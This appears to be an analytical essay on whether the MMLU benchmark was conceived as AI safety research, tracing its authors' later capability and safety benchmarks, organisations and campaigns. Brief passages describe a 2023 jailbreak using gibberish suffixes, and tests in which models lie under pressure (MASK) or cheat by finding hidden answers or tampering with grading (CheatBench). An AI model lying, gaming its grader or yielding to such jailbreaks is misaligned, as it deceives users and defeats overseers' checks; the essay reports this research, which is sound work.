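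The question may partly explain this, since the host asked Hendrycks how the team had put the benchmark together and why it had lasted so long. But later in the conversation he volunteered a safety reason for a different test, a set of pattern puzzles he was designing to be too hard for people. If the world ever wanted to limit how fast AI improves each year, he said, it would need a way to measure systems smarter than humans. So by 2024 he had a safety argument for measuring raw ability, and he didn't apply it to MMLU. This makes his account more believable, since he passed up an easy chance to improve the story, but it also counts somewhat against the idea that he chose all 57 subjects with safety in mind.

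He also said that researchers hadn't thought much about the ethics of benchmarks, largely because chatbots weren't capable of much harm. He was talking about the field in general, but he used the word "we".

Other late statements add little evidence. Hendrycks told Time in 2023 that his graduate research on safety had helped him become safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. He was describing his whole doctorate, and he had an obvious interest in presenting it as safety research. None of the other six authors seems to have explained publicly why they worked on the test.

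CAIS's research page omits MMLU and MATH, although it goes back to 2016 and includes ETHICS, from the month before MMLU. The page lists Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions from 2025, as a "Capability Benchmark", so CAIS doesn't exclude tests of general ability on principle. CAIS gives no reason for the omission, and the page may just be a selection. But Hendrycks directs CAIS, and he would probably have made sure MMLU was there if he regarded it as one of his main contributions to safety.

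## Does the test fit the rule for safety research that its authors later set?

In June 2022, less than two years after MMLU came out, two of its authors, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, published a rule that safety researchers should avoid making AI systems more capable in general. MMLU scores mostly reflect general ability, so the test seems to fit the rule poorly. That would count against a safety motive if the authors already held this principle when they built MMLU, but much less if they arrived at it later.

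### What the rule asks for

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) worried about what they called capabilities externalities, which occur when a researcher tries to improve some measure of safety and also makes the model more capable in general. They described general capabilities with examples such as accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside made the same case that year in Pragmatic AI Safety, a series of forum posts.

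Suppose a model scores 60% on a safety test and 50% on a test of general ability. Anna finds a method that raises the safety score to 70% and leaves general ability at 50%. Ben also reaches 70% on safety, but by training a larger model, which scores 60% on general ability. Hendrycks and Mazeika would say that only Anna has clearly made AI safer.

Hendrycks and Mazeika had two reasons for denying Ben the credit. A more intelligent model can avoid more accidents, but it can also do more damage if someone misuses it or loses control of it. Many people also already work on general ability, so Ben's gain would probably have come anyway. Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted safety research to improve safety more than would happen by default. They asked researchers to measure their effects on both safety and capabilities, and to improve the "safety-capabilities ratio".

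They used truthfulness as an example. Making a model more truthful can mean making it more accurate, better calibrated or more honest. Accuracy is a general capability, so they advised safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty instead. By this distinction, MMLU's headline score measures a capability, while the calibration results in the 2020 paper concern safety.

The rule applies only to safety research. Hendrycks and Mazeika said that greater capabilities have mixed effects on safety, and they didn't ask other researchers to stop working on capabilities. MMLU can't have broken the rule if it was an ordinary measurement project, but it counts as safety research if Hendrycks has focused on safety since his first paper, as he told The Cognitive Revolution.

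### Filling in the form for MMLU

Hendrycks and Mazeika also designed an "x-risk sheet", a questionnaire for researchers about their own safety papers. The first eight questions are about long-term effects, such as which hazards the work reduces and what disaster it might prevent. Six more are about the balance between safety and capabilities, and the last is for comments. They filled in sheets for five papers, but not for MMLU, which they don't mention anywhere in their paper.

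Researchers answer four of the six questions about balance by ticking a box if a warning sign is present. The table gives plausible answers for MMLU.

| Warning sign | MMLU as a whole | Law and morality questions |
|---|---|---|
| The work advances tasks that capabilities researchers already study | Yes, since answering questions was a standard goal for language models | Partly, since few earlier benchmarks covered these subjects |
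| It helps research on general abilities such as prediction and reasoning | Yes, since a high score requires knowledge and problem-solving | Probably, at least for law |
| General cognitive ability or education strongly predicts the skill in people | Yes, since most questions come from exams and courses | Yes for law, less clearly for everyday moral judgement |
| It advances safety by way of other capabilities | Yes, if it advances safety at all | Yes, if models learn law and ethics from general pretraining |

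Hendrycks and Mazeika warned that no single answer is decisive. Still, four ticks would make it very important to explain how the work improves safety more than general capabilities, which is one of the open questions. The best answer for MMLU would rest on its law and morality subjects, but they make up only about a fifth of the test.

One of the five completed sheets is for another benchmark, Jiminy Cricket (2021), which five of MMLU's authors helped make. It is a set of 25 text adventure games with labels showing which actions are morally good or bad. Hendrycks and Mazeika noted in its favour that the games overlapped with an existing collection, so the team was adding few new environments for developing raw capabilities. They evidently thought that a large new set of tests of raw ability would have counted against a safety project. MMLU added tests in 57 subjects, most of which measure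 raw ability.

MMLU does better on the questions about long-term effects. Hendrycks and Mazeika rated twelve research problems and gave moral decision-making top marks for both importance and neglect. They also thought it simplistic to demand that every project reduce some risk directly. They listed unexpected abilities among the hazards, and a broad exam could help a little in detecting those. So a researcher could name a real safety benefit of MMLU, but would struggle to show that it outweighed the help MMLU gave to capabilities research.

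### How closely do safety tests follow general ability?

In 2024, three of MMLU's authors helped replace this kind of judgement with a measurement. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigated how far scores on safety benchmarks follow general ability. The title is the paper's term for presenting capability gains as progress on safety. Hendrycks contributed the idea and made the main decisions about framing the results.

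They ran 12 capabilities benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH, on 26 chat models and 27 base models (models without the later training that prepares them for conversation). They put the scores in a table *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of columns on which the models differ most. If PC₁ is the list of weights, whose squares add up to 1, the score for model *i* is:

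Capabilities score*ᵢ* = (*B* · PC₁)*ᵢ*

With equal weights, each benchmark would have a weight of 1/√12 ≈ 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on all 12 would score about 3.5. Llama-3 70B Instruct scored 4.58, and the smallest Qwen model −7.56. This single score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results and 78.3% in the base models'.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, this is:

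ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 1, 3, 2, 4 on safety, then Σ*d*² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, or 80%.

The table shows some of the results for chat models. A higher score on the safety tests means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models look less safe.

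| Benchmark | What it rewards | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answering exam questions | 83.2% |
| ETHICS | Judging everyday moral questions | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text adventure games | −49.9% |
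| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capabilities benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low, and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured general ability.

They listed MMLU among the capabilities benchmarks without discussing whether it belonged there. Its high correlation is expected, because MMLU is one of the 12 tests that make up the capabilities score. ETHICS correlates with the score almost as closely, which is more surprising because it isn't one of those tests. Hendrycks and Basart had helped create ETHICS to assess moral knowledge, and four years later they classed it with the tests that developers could use for safetywashing. Its section on commonsense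 morality, the one most like MMLU's Moral Scenarios, had a correlation of 69.3%. Only the section on duties fell below the 40% line, at 38.8%.

More capable models knew more about ethics but behaved worse in the MACHIAVELLI games, although scores on the games varied little between models. Rohin Shah had raised roughly this problem about ETHICS in 2020.

The results also weaken the 2020 paper's request that researchers raise scores on law and morality. A developer could probably have met much of that request by training a bigger model, as Ben did in the example above. But a correlation across many models doesn't show that every way of raising a score also raises general ability. When the MMLU team gave RoBERTa extra pretraining on legal cases, they were trying to improve its knowledge of law in particular. A developer who did the same could have followed both the request and the later rule.

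Ren and colleagues considered a similar defence, that researchers can agree to compare safety methods on one fixed model. They replied that such agreements tend to break down once a benchmark becomes popular, because developers face pressure to raise the score however they can.

Calibration came out much better. Across chat models, the RMS calibration error used in the 2020 paper had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy on MMLU, which could easily be chance in a sample of 26. The Brier score, another common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 95.5%. Ren and colleagues explained the difference by splitting the Brier score into two parts:

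E[(*p* − *c*)²] + E[*p*(1 − *p*)]

Here *c* is confidence and *p* is accuracy at that confidence. The first term is the square of the RMS calibration error, and the second mostly reflects accuracy. A model that always states 50% confidence and is right half the time gets 0 + 0.25. One that always states 90% and is right nine times in ten gets 0 + 0.09. Lower scores are better, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated, though both are perfectly calibrated. The 2020 MMLU paper used the RMS error, which fits the later rule.

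Ren and colleagues also warned about "safety by association", the habit of treating work as safety research because well-known safety researchers did it. This is a good reason not to classify MMLU based only on Hendrycks's description of his own career.

### Is measuring the same as improving?

One defence of MMLU is that it didn't make any model more capable. Its authors released questions and scores, not a better way to train models. Hendrycks and Mazeika also aim their practical advice mainly at people who develop methods, asking them to check whether their method could increase general capabilities.

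But this defence conflicts with what the same people believed about benchmarks. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that concrete goals and metrics drive nearly all progress in machine learning, and that good benchmarks "spur large community research efforts". The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics* likewise advises people who want to influence the field to define metrics for the problems they care about. By the same reasoning, a capabilities benchmark presumably speeds up work on capabilities. Hendrycks seems to have thought MMLU had some influence of this kind, since he told The Cognitive Revolution in 2024 that it would "cease to be a guide for frontier development" once models reached about 90%.

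A better defence is that people preparing for powerful AI need to know how capable it is. Ren and colleagues gave two main purposes for a benchmark: to set up an implicit competition between developers, and to provide information about what models can do, which can guide policy. A close correlation with general ability is a strength for the second purpose, and is a problem only when someone presents the score as a measure of safety.

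This gives MMLU a safety rationale that the rule doesn't clearly exclude. But the authors' safety argument in 2020 was different and concerned only law and morality.

### Did the authors already have the rule in 2020?

Hendrycks couldn't have deliberately broken a rule he hadn't thought of yet, and he has said that his ideas about safety research were still confused in the autumn of 2020. But he already had some of the ideas behind the rule. The idea of advancing safety faster than capabilities goes back at least to a 2002 paper by Nick Bostrom, which Hendrycks and Mazeika cite. In the forum series, Hendrycks and Woodside said that some of the people behind their approach had been developing it for several years.

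The best evidence is a benchmark for image classifiers that Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. It included robustness measures designed to control for general ability, so Hendrycks knew before MMLU that a safety score can rise simply because a model has become better overall.

Hendrycks and his coauthors could have used a similar control in MMLU, since they reported a separate score for each subject. For instance, they could have asked developers to raise the Professional Law score relative to the average of the other subjects. A model that gained ten points in every subject would then have earned no credit. Instead, they asked for higher scores on law and morality without this condition. Perhaps Hendrycks hadn't yet turned his practice with image classifiers into a general principle, or perhaps he didn't think of MMLU as a safety metric that needed the control.

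### Scores that should stay low

By 2024 Hendrycks made a different distinction, between benchmarks on which progress is welcome and those on which it is dangerous. When the host of The Cognitive Revolution asked him about the responsibility of people who make benchmarks, he said that for some tests you don't want "hill climbing", which means repeatedly adjusting models to raise their score.

His example was a planned test of skill in creating and manipulating viruses. The model would see a photograph of a virology student's laboratory bench, read a goal and say what to do next. High scores could mean that models can help someone make a biological weapon, so he wanted scores to stay low. He also worried about a benchmark that rewards AI agents for making money online, because the easiest way to do that might be to scam people.

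He didn't put MMLU in this category. He expected a model about ten times larger than GPT-4 to score above 90% on it, and didn't suggest that this would be unwelcome.

However, the two kinds of score tend to rise together. The WMDP result shows that more capable models usually know more that would be useful for biological weapons, and Ren and colleagues found nearly the same for chemical weapons and cyberattacks. A developer that raises a model's general ability should therefore expect the model's dangerous knowledge to rise too, unless the developer removes or blocks that knowledge. Hendrycks's distinction helps developers decide what to aim for, but it doesn't make progress on a general exam harmless.

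He was evidently still interested in legal understanding. In the same answer, he said he was thinking of recommending that xAI require its AI systems to exercise reasonable care, meaning that they shouldn't foreseeably cause the kinds of harm that lead to lawsuits. A model could hardly do that without a good grasp of tort law, the subject he remembered starting from when he built MMLU.

### Researchers who reject the rule

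Some safety researchers think the rule itself is wrong. In an online discussion of capabilities externalities, one of them, who had done early work on training models with human feedback, compared two imaginary projects. The clean project produces 1 unit of safety progress and no capabilities progress. The mixed project produces 10 units of safety progress and 1 of capabilities progress. A strict safety-capabilities ratio favours the clean project without limit, since its denominator is zero, but the critic preferred the mixed one. The critic suggested judging a project by:

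value = safety progress − *X* × acceleration of AI

Here *X* is the amount of safety progress needed to offset one unit of acceleration. The clean project is worth 1 and the mixed project 10 − *X*, so the mixed project is better whenever *X* is less than 9.

The critic also thought the side effects were small. The critic argued that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored side effects, they might speed up overall progress by less than 1%. The critic called this argument rough, and still had some sympathy for a narrower rule against building bigger models sooner to study their safety.

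A defender of the rule replied that the critic was treating anything that makes AI more valuable as a capability. A more reliable product may sell better without being more intelligent. This distinction seems right, but it doesn't refute the critic's arithmetic. If the critic is correct, MMLU could have been worthwhile safety research despite its externalities, as long as people working on safety learned enough from it.

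Even if we accept the rule, MMLU's poor fit with it is weak evidence of what its authors wanted in 2020. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote the rule partly because they thought well-intentioned safety researchers could advance capabilities by accident. If they were right, a team that cared about safety could easily have built a test like MMLU, and so could a team that only wanted a harder exam. A test that clearly satisfied the rule would have been better evidence of motive, because people interested only in measuring ability would have had little reason to build one.

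## How do the 2020 aims compare with the organisations the authors later built?

After 2020, Dan Hendrycks founded a nonprofit that studies AI risk and campaigns about it, Jacob Steinhardt founded a lab that builds tools for examining AI systems, and other MMLU authors went to AI developers or into computer security. Some of this work, especially the new exams, closely continues the 2020 paper, but nothing in the paper corresponds to the campaigning.

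### Where the seven authors went

Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in San Francisco in 2022. Its mission, according to its *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, is to reduce those risks by doing research, training more safety researchers and advocating safety standards. Its two main early donors, Open Philanthropy and the FTX Foundation, together gave about $13 million. The FTX Foundation was the charity of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022.

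The Center for AI Safety's *Research Projects* page lists 36 papers dated after MMLU. The table counts how many of them name each author.

| Author of MMLU | Work after 2020 | Papers out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Dan Hendrycks | Founded CAIS | 31 |
| Mantas Mazeika | Researcher at CAIS | 21 |
| Andy Zou | Co-founded Gray Swan, by one account | 13 |
| Steven Basart | SpaceX, then CAIS | 9 |
| Dawn Song | Professor at Berkeley | 7 |
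| Jacob Steinhardt | Professor at Berkeley, co-founded Transluce | 6 |
| Collin Burns | OpenAI, later Anthropic | 0 |

The counts slightly understate Zou's and Hendrycks's shares because one entry, a 2024 paper on building refusals more deeply into a model, has no authors listed. The Cognitive Revolution credits both of them with that paper.

Basart worked on satellite programmes at SpaceX from February 2021 until he joined CAIS in May 2022, according to The Org's *Steven Basart*. MATS's *Steven Basart* describes his job at CAIS as evaluating data and building infrastructure for safety projects. His time at SpaceX is weak evidence that an AI catastrophe wasn't his main concern in 2020.

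Burns joined OpenAI and was the first author of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which investigated whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The experiment was an analogy for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. This is safety research, but it draws more on the supervision problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* than on a knowledge test like MMLU.

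Steinhardt kept his post at Berkeley and launched Transluce in October 2024, according to SCAI's *Jacob STEINHARDT*. Transluce is a nonprofit that builds public tools for understanding and debugging AI systems. In *Introducing Transluce*, a letter signed Jacob and Sara, its founders said they wanted users to be able to search for cases in which "features related to deception are firing internally" but don't show in what the model writes. Hendrycks and colleagues had wanted MMLU to find a model's blind spots. Transluce has a similar purpose, but it examines the model's internal workings as well as its answers. It relies mostly on outside funding, with earned revenue making up about 20% of the total, according to its appeal for donations, Manifund's *Transluce fund scalable democratic oversight of AI*.

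Sources differ on whether Zou co-founded Gray Swan, a company that looks for ways to make AI systems misbehave and sells protection against them. A directory entry, *Gray Swan AI*, lists Zou, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson as its founders in 2024. The company's own pages from 2026 list only Kolter and Fredrikson as co-founders. These pages include *Research-First AI Security* and Link's (2026) *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, which announces a $40 million investment led by Wing Venture Capital and Madrona.

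Gray Swan grew out of research that Zou led. In 2023 he, Kolter, Fredrikson and others showed that adding a string of apparent gibberish to a request could make chatbots answer questions they were trained to refuse. The company now has over 23,000 people hunting for such weaknesses. Its stated mission is to let the world use AI "safely and securely", which is also what a business such as a bank would want for its chatbot.

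### A harder exam

Humanity's Last Exam is the most direct successor to MMLU. CAIS released it in January 2025 with Scale AI, a company that labels data for AI developers, and *Nature* published the paper in 2026. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) explains that leading models were scoring above 90% on MMLU, which limited what anyone could learn from it. Hendrycks and colleagues had made the same complaint about GLUE and SuperGLUE in 2020. Hendrycks and Mazeika helped organise the new exam, and Zou and Song are among its hundreds of contributors.

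Hendrycks gave the *New York Times* a more personal account, as he had for MMLU. He said Elon Musk had looked at MMLU's questions and complained that they were only undergraduate level.

The team collected questions in almost the opposite way from 2020. Students had copied MMLU's questions from free websites, with no check on whether models could answer them. For Humanity's Last Exam, academics and other experts wrote new questions, competing for a share of $500,000 in prizes. Each question had to have one clear answer that a quick internet search wouldn't find. It then went through these steps:

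1. Several leading models tried the question. If they could answer it, the organisers rejected it. For multiple-choice questions they allowed one model to be right, since it might have guessed.
2. Reviewers with graduate training in the field gave feedback, and the writer revised the question.
3. Organisers and experts chose which questions to keep.
4. After release, the public could report faulty questions.

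Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write questions the models couldn't answer, and about 13,000 succeeded. The final exam has 2,500 questions. Some include an image, and most need a short written answer instead of a multiple-choice letter. Unlike MMLU, the exam also has a private set of questions, which the team kept to check whether developers had tuned their models to the public ones.

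At release the best models scored below 10%. Phan and colleagues took the low scores as a sign of a large gap between models and human experts. There must have been a gap, but the selection of questions exaggerated it, because the organisers had removed every question the models could answer.

The same problem affects calibration, which the new exam measures with the RMS error used in the 2020 paper. Every model had an error above 70%, while GPT-3's error on MMLU's elementary mathematics was 19.4%. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence and gets 100 wrong. If the organisers keep only those 100 questions, the model will appear 90% confident and never right, an error of 90 points. The real models were probably overconfident as well, but the figure can't show by how much.

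The stated audience had grown too. The 2020 paper addressed researchers, while Phan and colleagues also wanted to inform policymaking and the public. By then Hendrycks had spent two years trying to influence governments, so the stated interest in policymaking was probably sincere.

### From exams to paid work

Phan and colleagues designed their exam to be the last broad academic test with fixed answers. CAIS and Scale AI's next major test of ability, the Remote Labor Index, isn't an exam. Mazeika was one of its lead authors, and Basart and Hendrycks also worked on it.

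The index tests AI agents on real projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as product animations, architectural drawings and small video games. The 240 projects took the freelancers an average of about 29 hours each. The agent gets the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. People then judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the freelancer's version.

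When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is a gain of almost 39 points in 13 months. The best MMLU score took two and a half years to rise about as far, from GPT-3's 43.9% to GPT-4's 86.4%.

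The 2020 paper had proposed a similar idea, the "Turk Test". The index uses far longer and more skilled jobs, but both replace exam questions with work that somebody would pay for. Hendrycks and Mazeika, two of the three MMLU authors who worked on the index, had also been involved in the rule that safety researchers shouldn't advance capabilities. The Center for AI Safety still lists a version of that rule in its guiding principles, yet it labels Humanity's Last Exam, the EnigmaEval puzzles and the index "Capability Benchmark". It evidently regards measuring ability as compatible with the rule.

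### Uneven ability, five years later

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song, Zou, Mazeika and 27 others, extended the idea of lopsided performance far beyond school subjects. It defined AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divided that adult's abilities into ten using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which mental skills tend to go together in people.

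Each ability is worth up to ten points, so a full score is 100%. These were the results for two OpenAI models:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
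| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

By this measure, most of what MMLU tests makes up about a tenth of general intelligence, or somewhat more if we include its mathematics questions. Only one of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from general knowledge. The definition is therefore consistent with the 2020 paper's point that a single average hides a great deal, but it also implies that MMLU's 57 subjects were a much narrower sample of ability than they seemed.

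The choice of weights is open to criticism because nobody has shown that hearing matters exactly as much as mathematics, and skills that occur together in people may not do so in machines. OpenAI's charter avoids the problem by defining AGI in terms of economically valuable work, which is closer to what the Remote Labor Index measures.

Fares Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objected to adding up the scores, because a strength in one ability then makes up for the complete absence of another. He suggested a family of averages that penalise weak points to different degrees:

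*M*ₚ = ((*x*₁ᵖ + … + *x*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the scores for the *n* abilities, each between 0 and 1. With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57%. With *p* = ½ the weak abilities count for more, and GPT-5 gets about 49%. If a model scores zero on any ability, as GPT-5 did on long-term memory, its overall score approaches zero as *p* does. Fourati averaged the scores over values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gave GPT-5 about 24%.

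Hendrycks and his co-authors saw part of this problem, warning that a system could score 90% and still be seriously impaired, like a person with amnesia, if it couldn't form lasting memories. They still published the total, which is what most people remember. Much the same happened with MMLU, though its makers wanted researchers to look at 57 separate scores.

### Testing behaviour as well as knowledge

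CAIS kept working on models' grasp of morality, but several of its later tests look at what a model does with that understanding.

MASK, a test of honesty from March 2025, first uses a neutral question to establish what a model believes. It then puts the model in a situation where it has some reason to lie, such as writing publicity for a company with something to hide, and checks whether its statements contradict that belief. According to the Center for AI Safety's summary, larger models were more accurate but no more honest. An exam like MMLU would have recorded only the improvement in accuracy.

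CheatBench, from September 2026, gives AI agents difficult assignments and chances to cheat, such as by finding hidden answers or interfering with the grading. The researchers then examine what the agents do. Any current model could presumably explain why copying another agent's work is wrong, so asking about it would show very little.

Rohin Shah had raised this difficulty about ETHICS in 2020. Hendrycks and Mazeika worked on both of the new tests. Their lasting concern with values is a better sign of continuity than the exams are, because a researcher who only wanted to measure ability would have had less reason to study values. But the need for new tests suggests that the moral questions in MMLU were not much of a safety measure.

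### Knowledge that models shouldn't have

In March 2024 a large team that included Hendrycks, Mazeika, Basart and Zou released WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Like MMLU, it is a multiple-choice test. The Center for AI Safety describes it as 4,157 questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions test knowledge close to what an attacker would need, and the team removed the most sensitive material before publishing them.

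A high score on WMDP is a sign that a model may know things that could help someone do serious harm. Researchers can also use the questions to test unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model after training.

A method that made a model forget everything would pass such a test easily, so the team used MMLU to check that other knowledge had survived. Their own unlearning method brought one model's scores on the biology and computer security questions close to the level of guessing, while its MMLU score fell by about one point. MMLU thus became a way for safety researchers to measure the ordinary knowledge that a safer model should keep, a use the 2020 paper doesn't mention.

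"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" doesn't anticipate WMDP, a later benchmark that treats knowledge useful for building weapons as a hazard. Hendrycks and colleagues included weapons of mass destruction in their Security Studies questions, but they treated a low score there as a gap in the model's knowledge, like a low score in chemistry. Models in 2020 knew too little to help anyone build a weapon, so the later concern may reflect better models more than a change in the authors' values.

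### Campaigning

The 2020 paper recommended that other researchers concentrate on law and morality, and made no requests of governments or the public. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. TIME counted more than 500 prominent signatories that year, and CAIS now counts over 700. They include Song, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

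Hendrycks only implied the risk of extinction in his 2021 research agenda, but his 2023 statement was entirely about it. Given what he had told other safety researchers in late 2020, what he could say publicly had probably changed more than what he believed. By 2023 he had also told TIME that an international arms race in AI would have an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe that killed most or all of humanity.

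Hendrycks also had a large part in drafting SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have set safety rules for advanced AI. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In 2025 Hendrycks wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states deter one another from racing to build superintelligent AI, partly by threatening sabotage.

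CAIS's latest campaign targets a single company, Anthropic. CAIS published the MisAnthropic Statement on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) accused Anthropic of presenting itself as safe while recklessly trying to build AI that improves itself. CAIS also objected that Anthropic had dropped a commitment to pause development unilaterally and had lobbied to weaken safety bills, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. The signatories range from safety researchers to people who want AI built as fast as possible. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

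This campaign doesn't show what motivated MMLU, because Anthropic didn't exist when the test came out. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Steinhardt and signed the CAIS statement of 2023, and Burns went to work for the company. People who shared a concern about AI in 2020 have since come to very different views on how to address it.

### Advising AI companies

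Hendrycks was warning about competition between AI developers when Musk launched xAI in July 2023 and made him its safety adviser. CAIS had responded to early reports of the company by warning in its newsletter, which Hendrycks edits, that another competitor would leave less time for safety.

Hendrycks told TIME that the warning still stood and that he regarded competitive pressure as the largest risk. But he expected xAI to become a leading developer with or without him, given Musk's resources, and he preferred to help make its systems safer. This is a reasonable defence if xAI listens to him, but otherwise his name may mainly help the company look responsible. CAIS later accused Anthropic of using its own safety reputation in much the same way.

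Hendrycks took a salary of $1 a year from xAI and no shares. In November 2024 he also became an adviser to Scale AI, again without shares, and joked that the job paid twelve times as much. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, reported that Hendrycks had invested in Gray Swan while working on SB 1047. Critics called this a conflict of interest because the bill would have required some developers to use auditing tools of the kind Gray Swan makes. He replied that he would sell his stake and carry on as an unpaid adviser.

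Scale AI, the partner on Humanity's Last Exam, sells data to companies that train AI models. A hard and famous benchmark gives those companies a reason to buy more data, so Scale could gain from the exam even if Hendrycks earns almost nothing. That doesn't make the exam a bad one, and the partnership began several years after MMLU. But it shows how hard it is to separate safety, measurement and commerce in this work, even with much better records than we have for 2020.

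### How much do later careers show?

Hendrycks described his motives at the time, and his later career adds little to that account. The views of Basart, Mazeika and Zou in 2020 are mostly unknown. Their later careers make it somewhat more likely that they were already interested in safety, though Mazeika and Basart went to work for Hendrycks and may have picked up the interest from him.

MMLU may also have helped its authors build their later organisations. It made them well known, and a reputation helps with raising money, recruiting staff and getting politicians' attention. LawZero's *Jacob Steinhardt* introduces him as the person who designed MMLU, although he was one of seven authors, and mentions the test next to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. LawZero is a safety organisation, yet it describes MMLU as a way of measuring capabilities. A successful benchmark would have brought its authors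 these benefits whatever their reasons for building it.

A creator's later career in safety is not enough to make a benchmark a safety project. Samuel Bowman helped create GLUE and SuperGLUE and later led alignment research at Anthropic, but hardly anyone describes those benchmarks as safety projects, and their papers give little reason to. The case for calling MMLU a safety project is stronger only because its authors were already working on safety in 2020 and wrote about aligning AI with human values in the paper.
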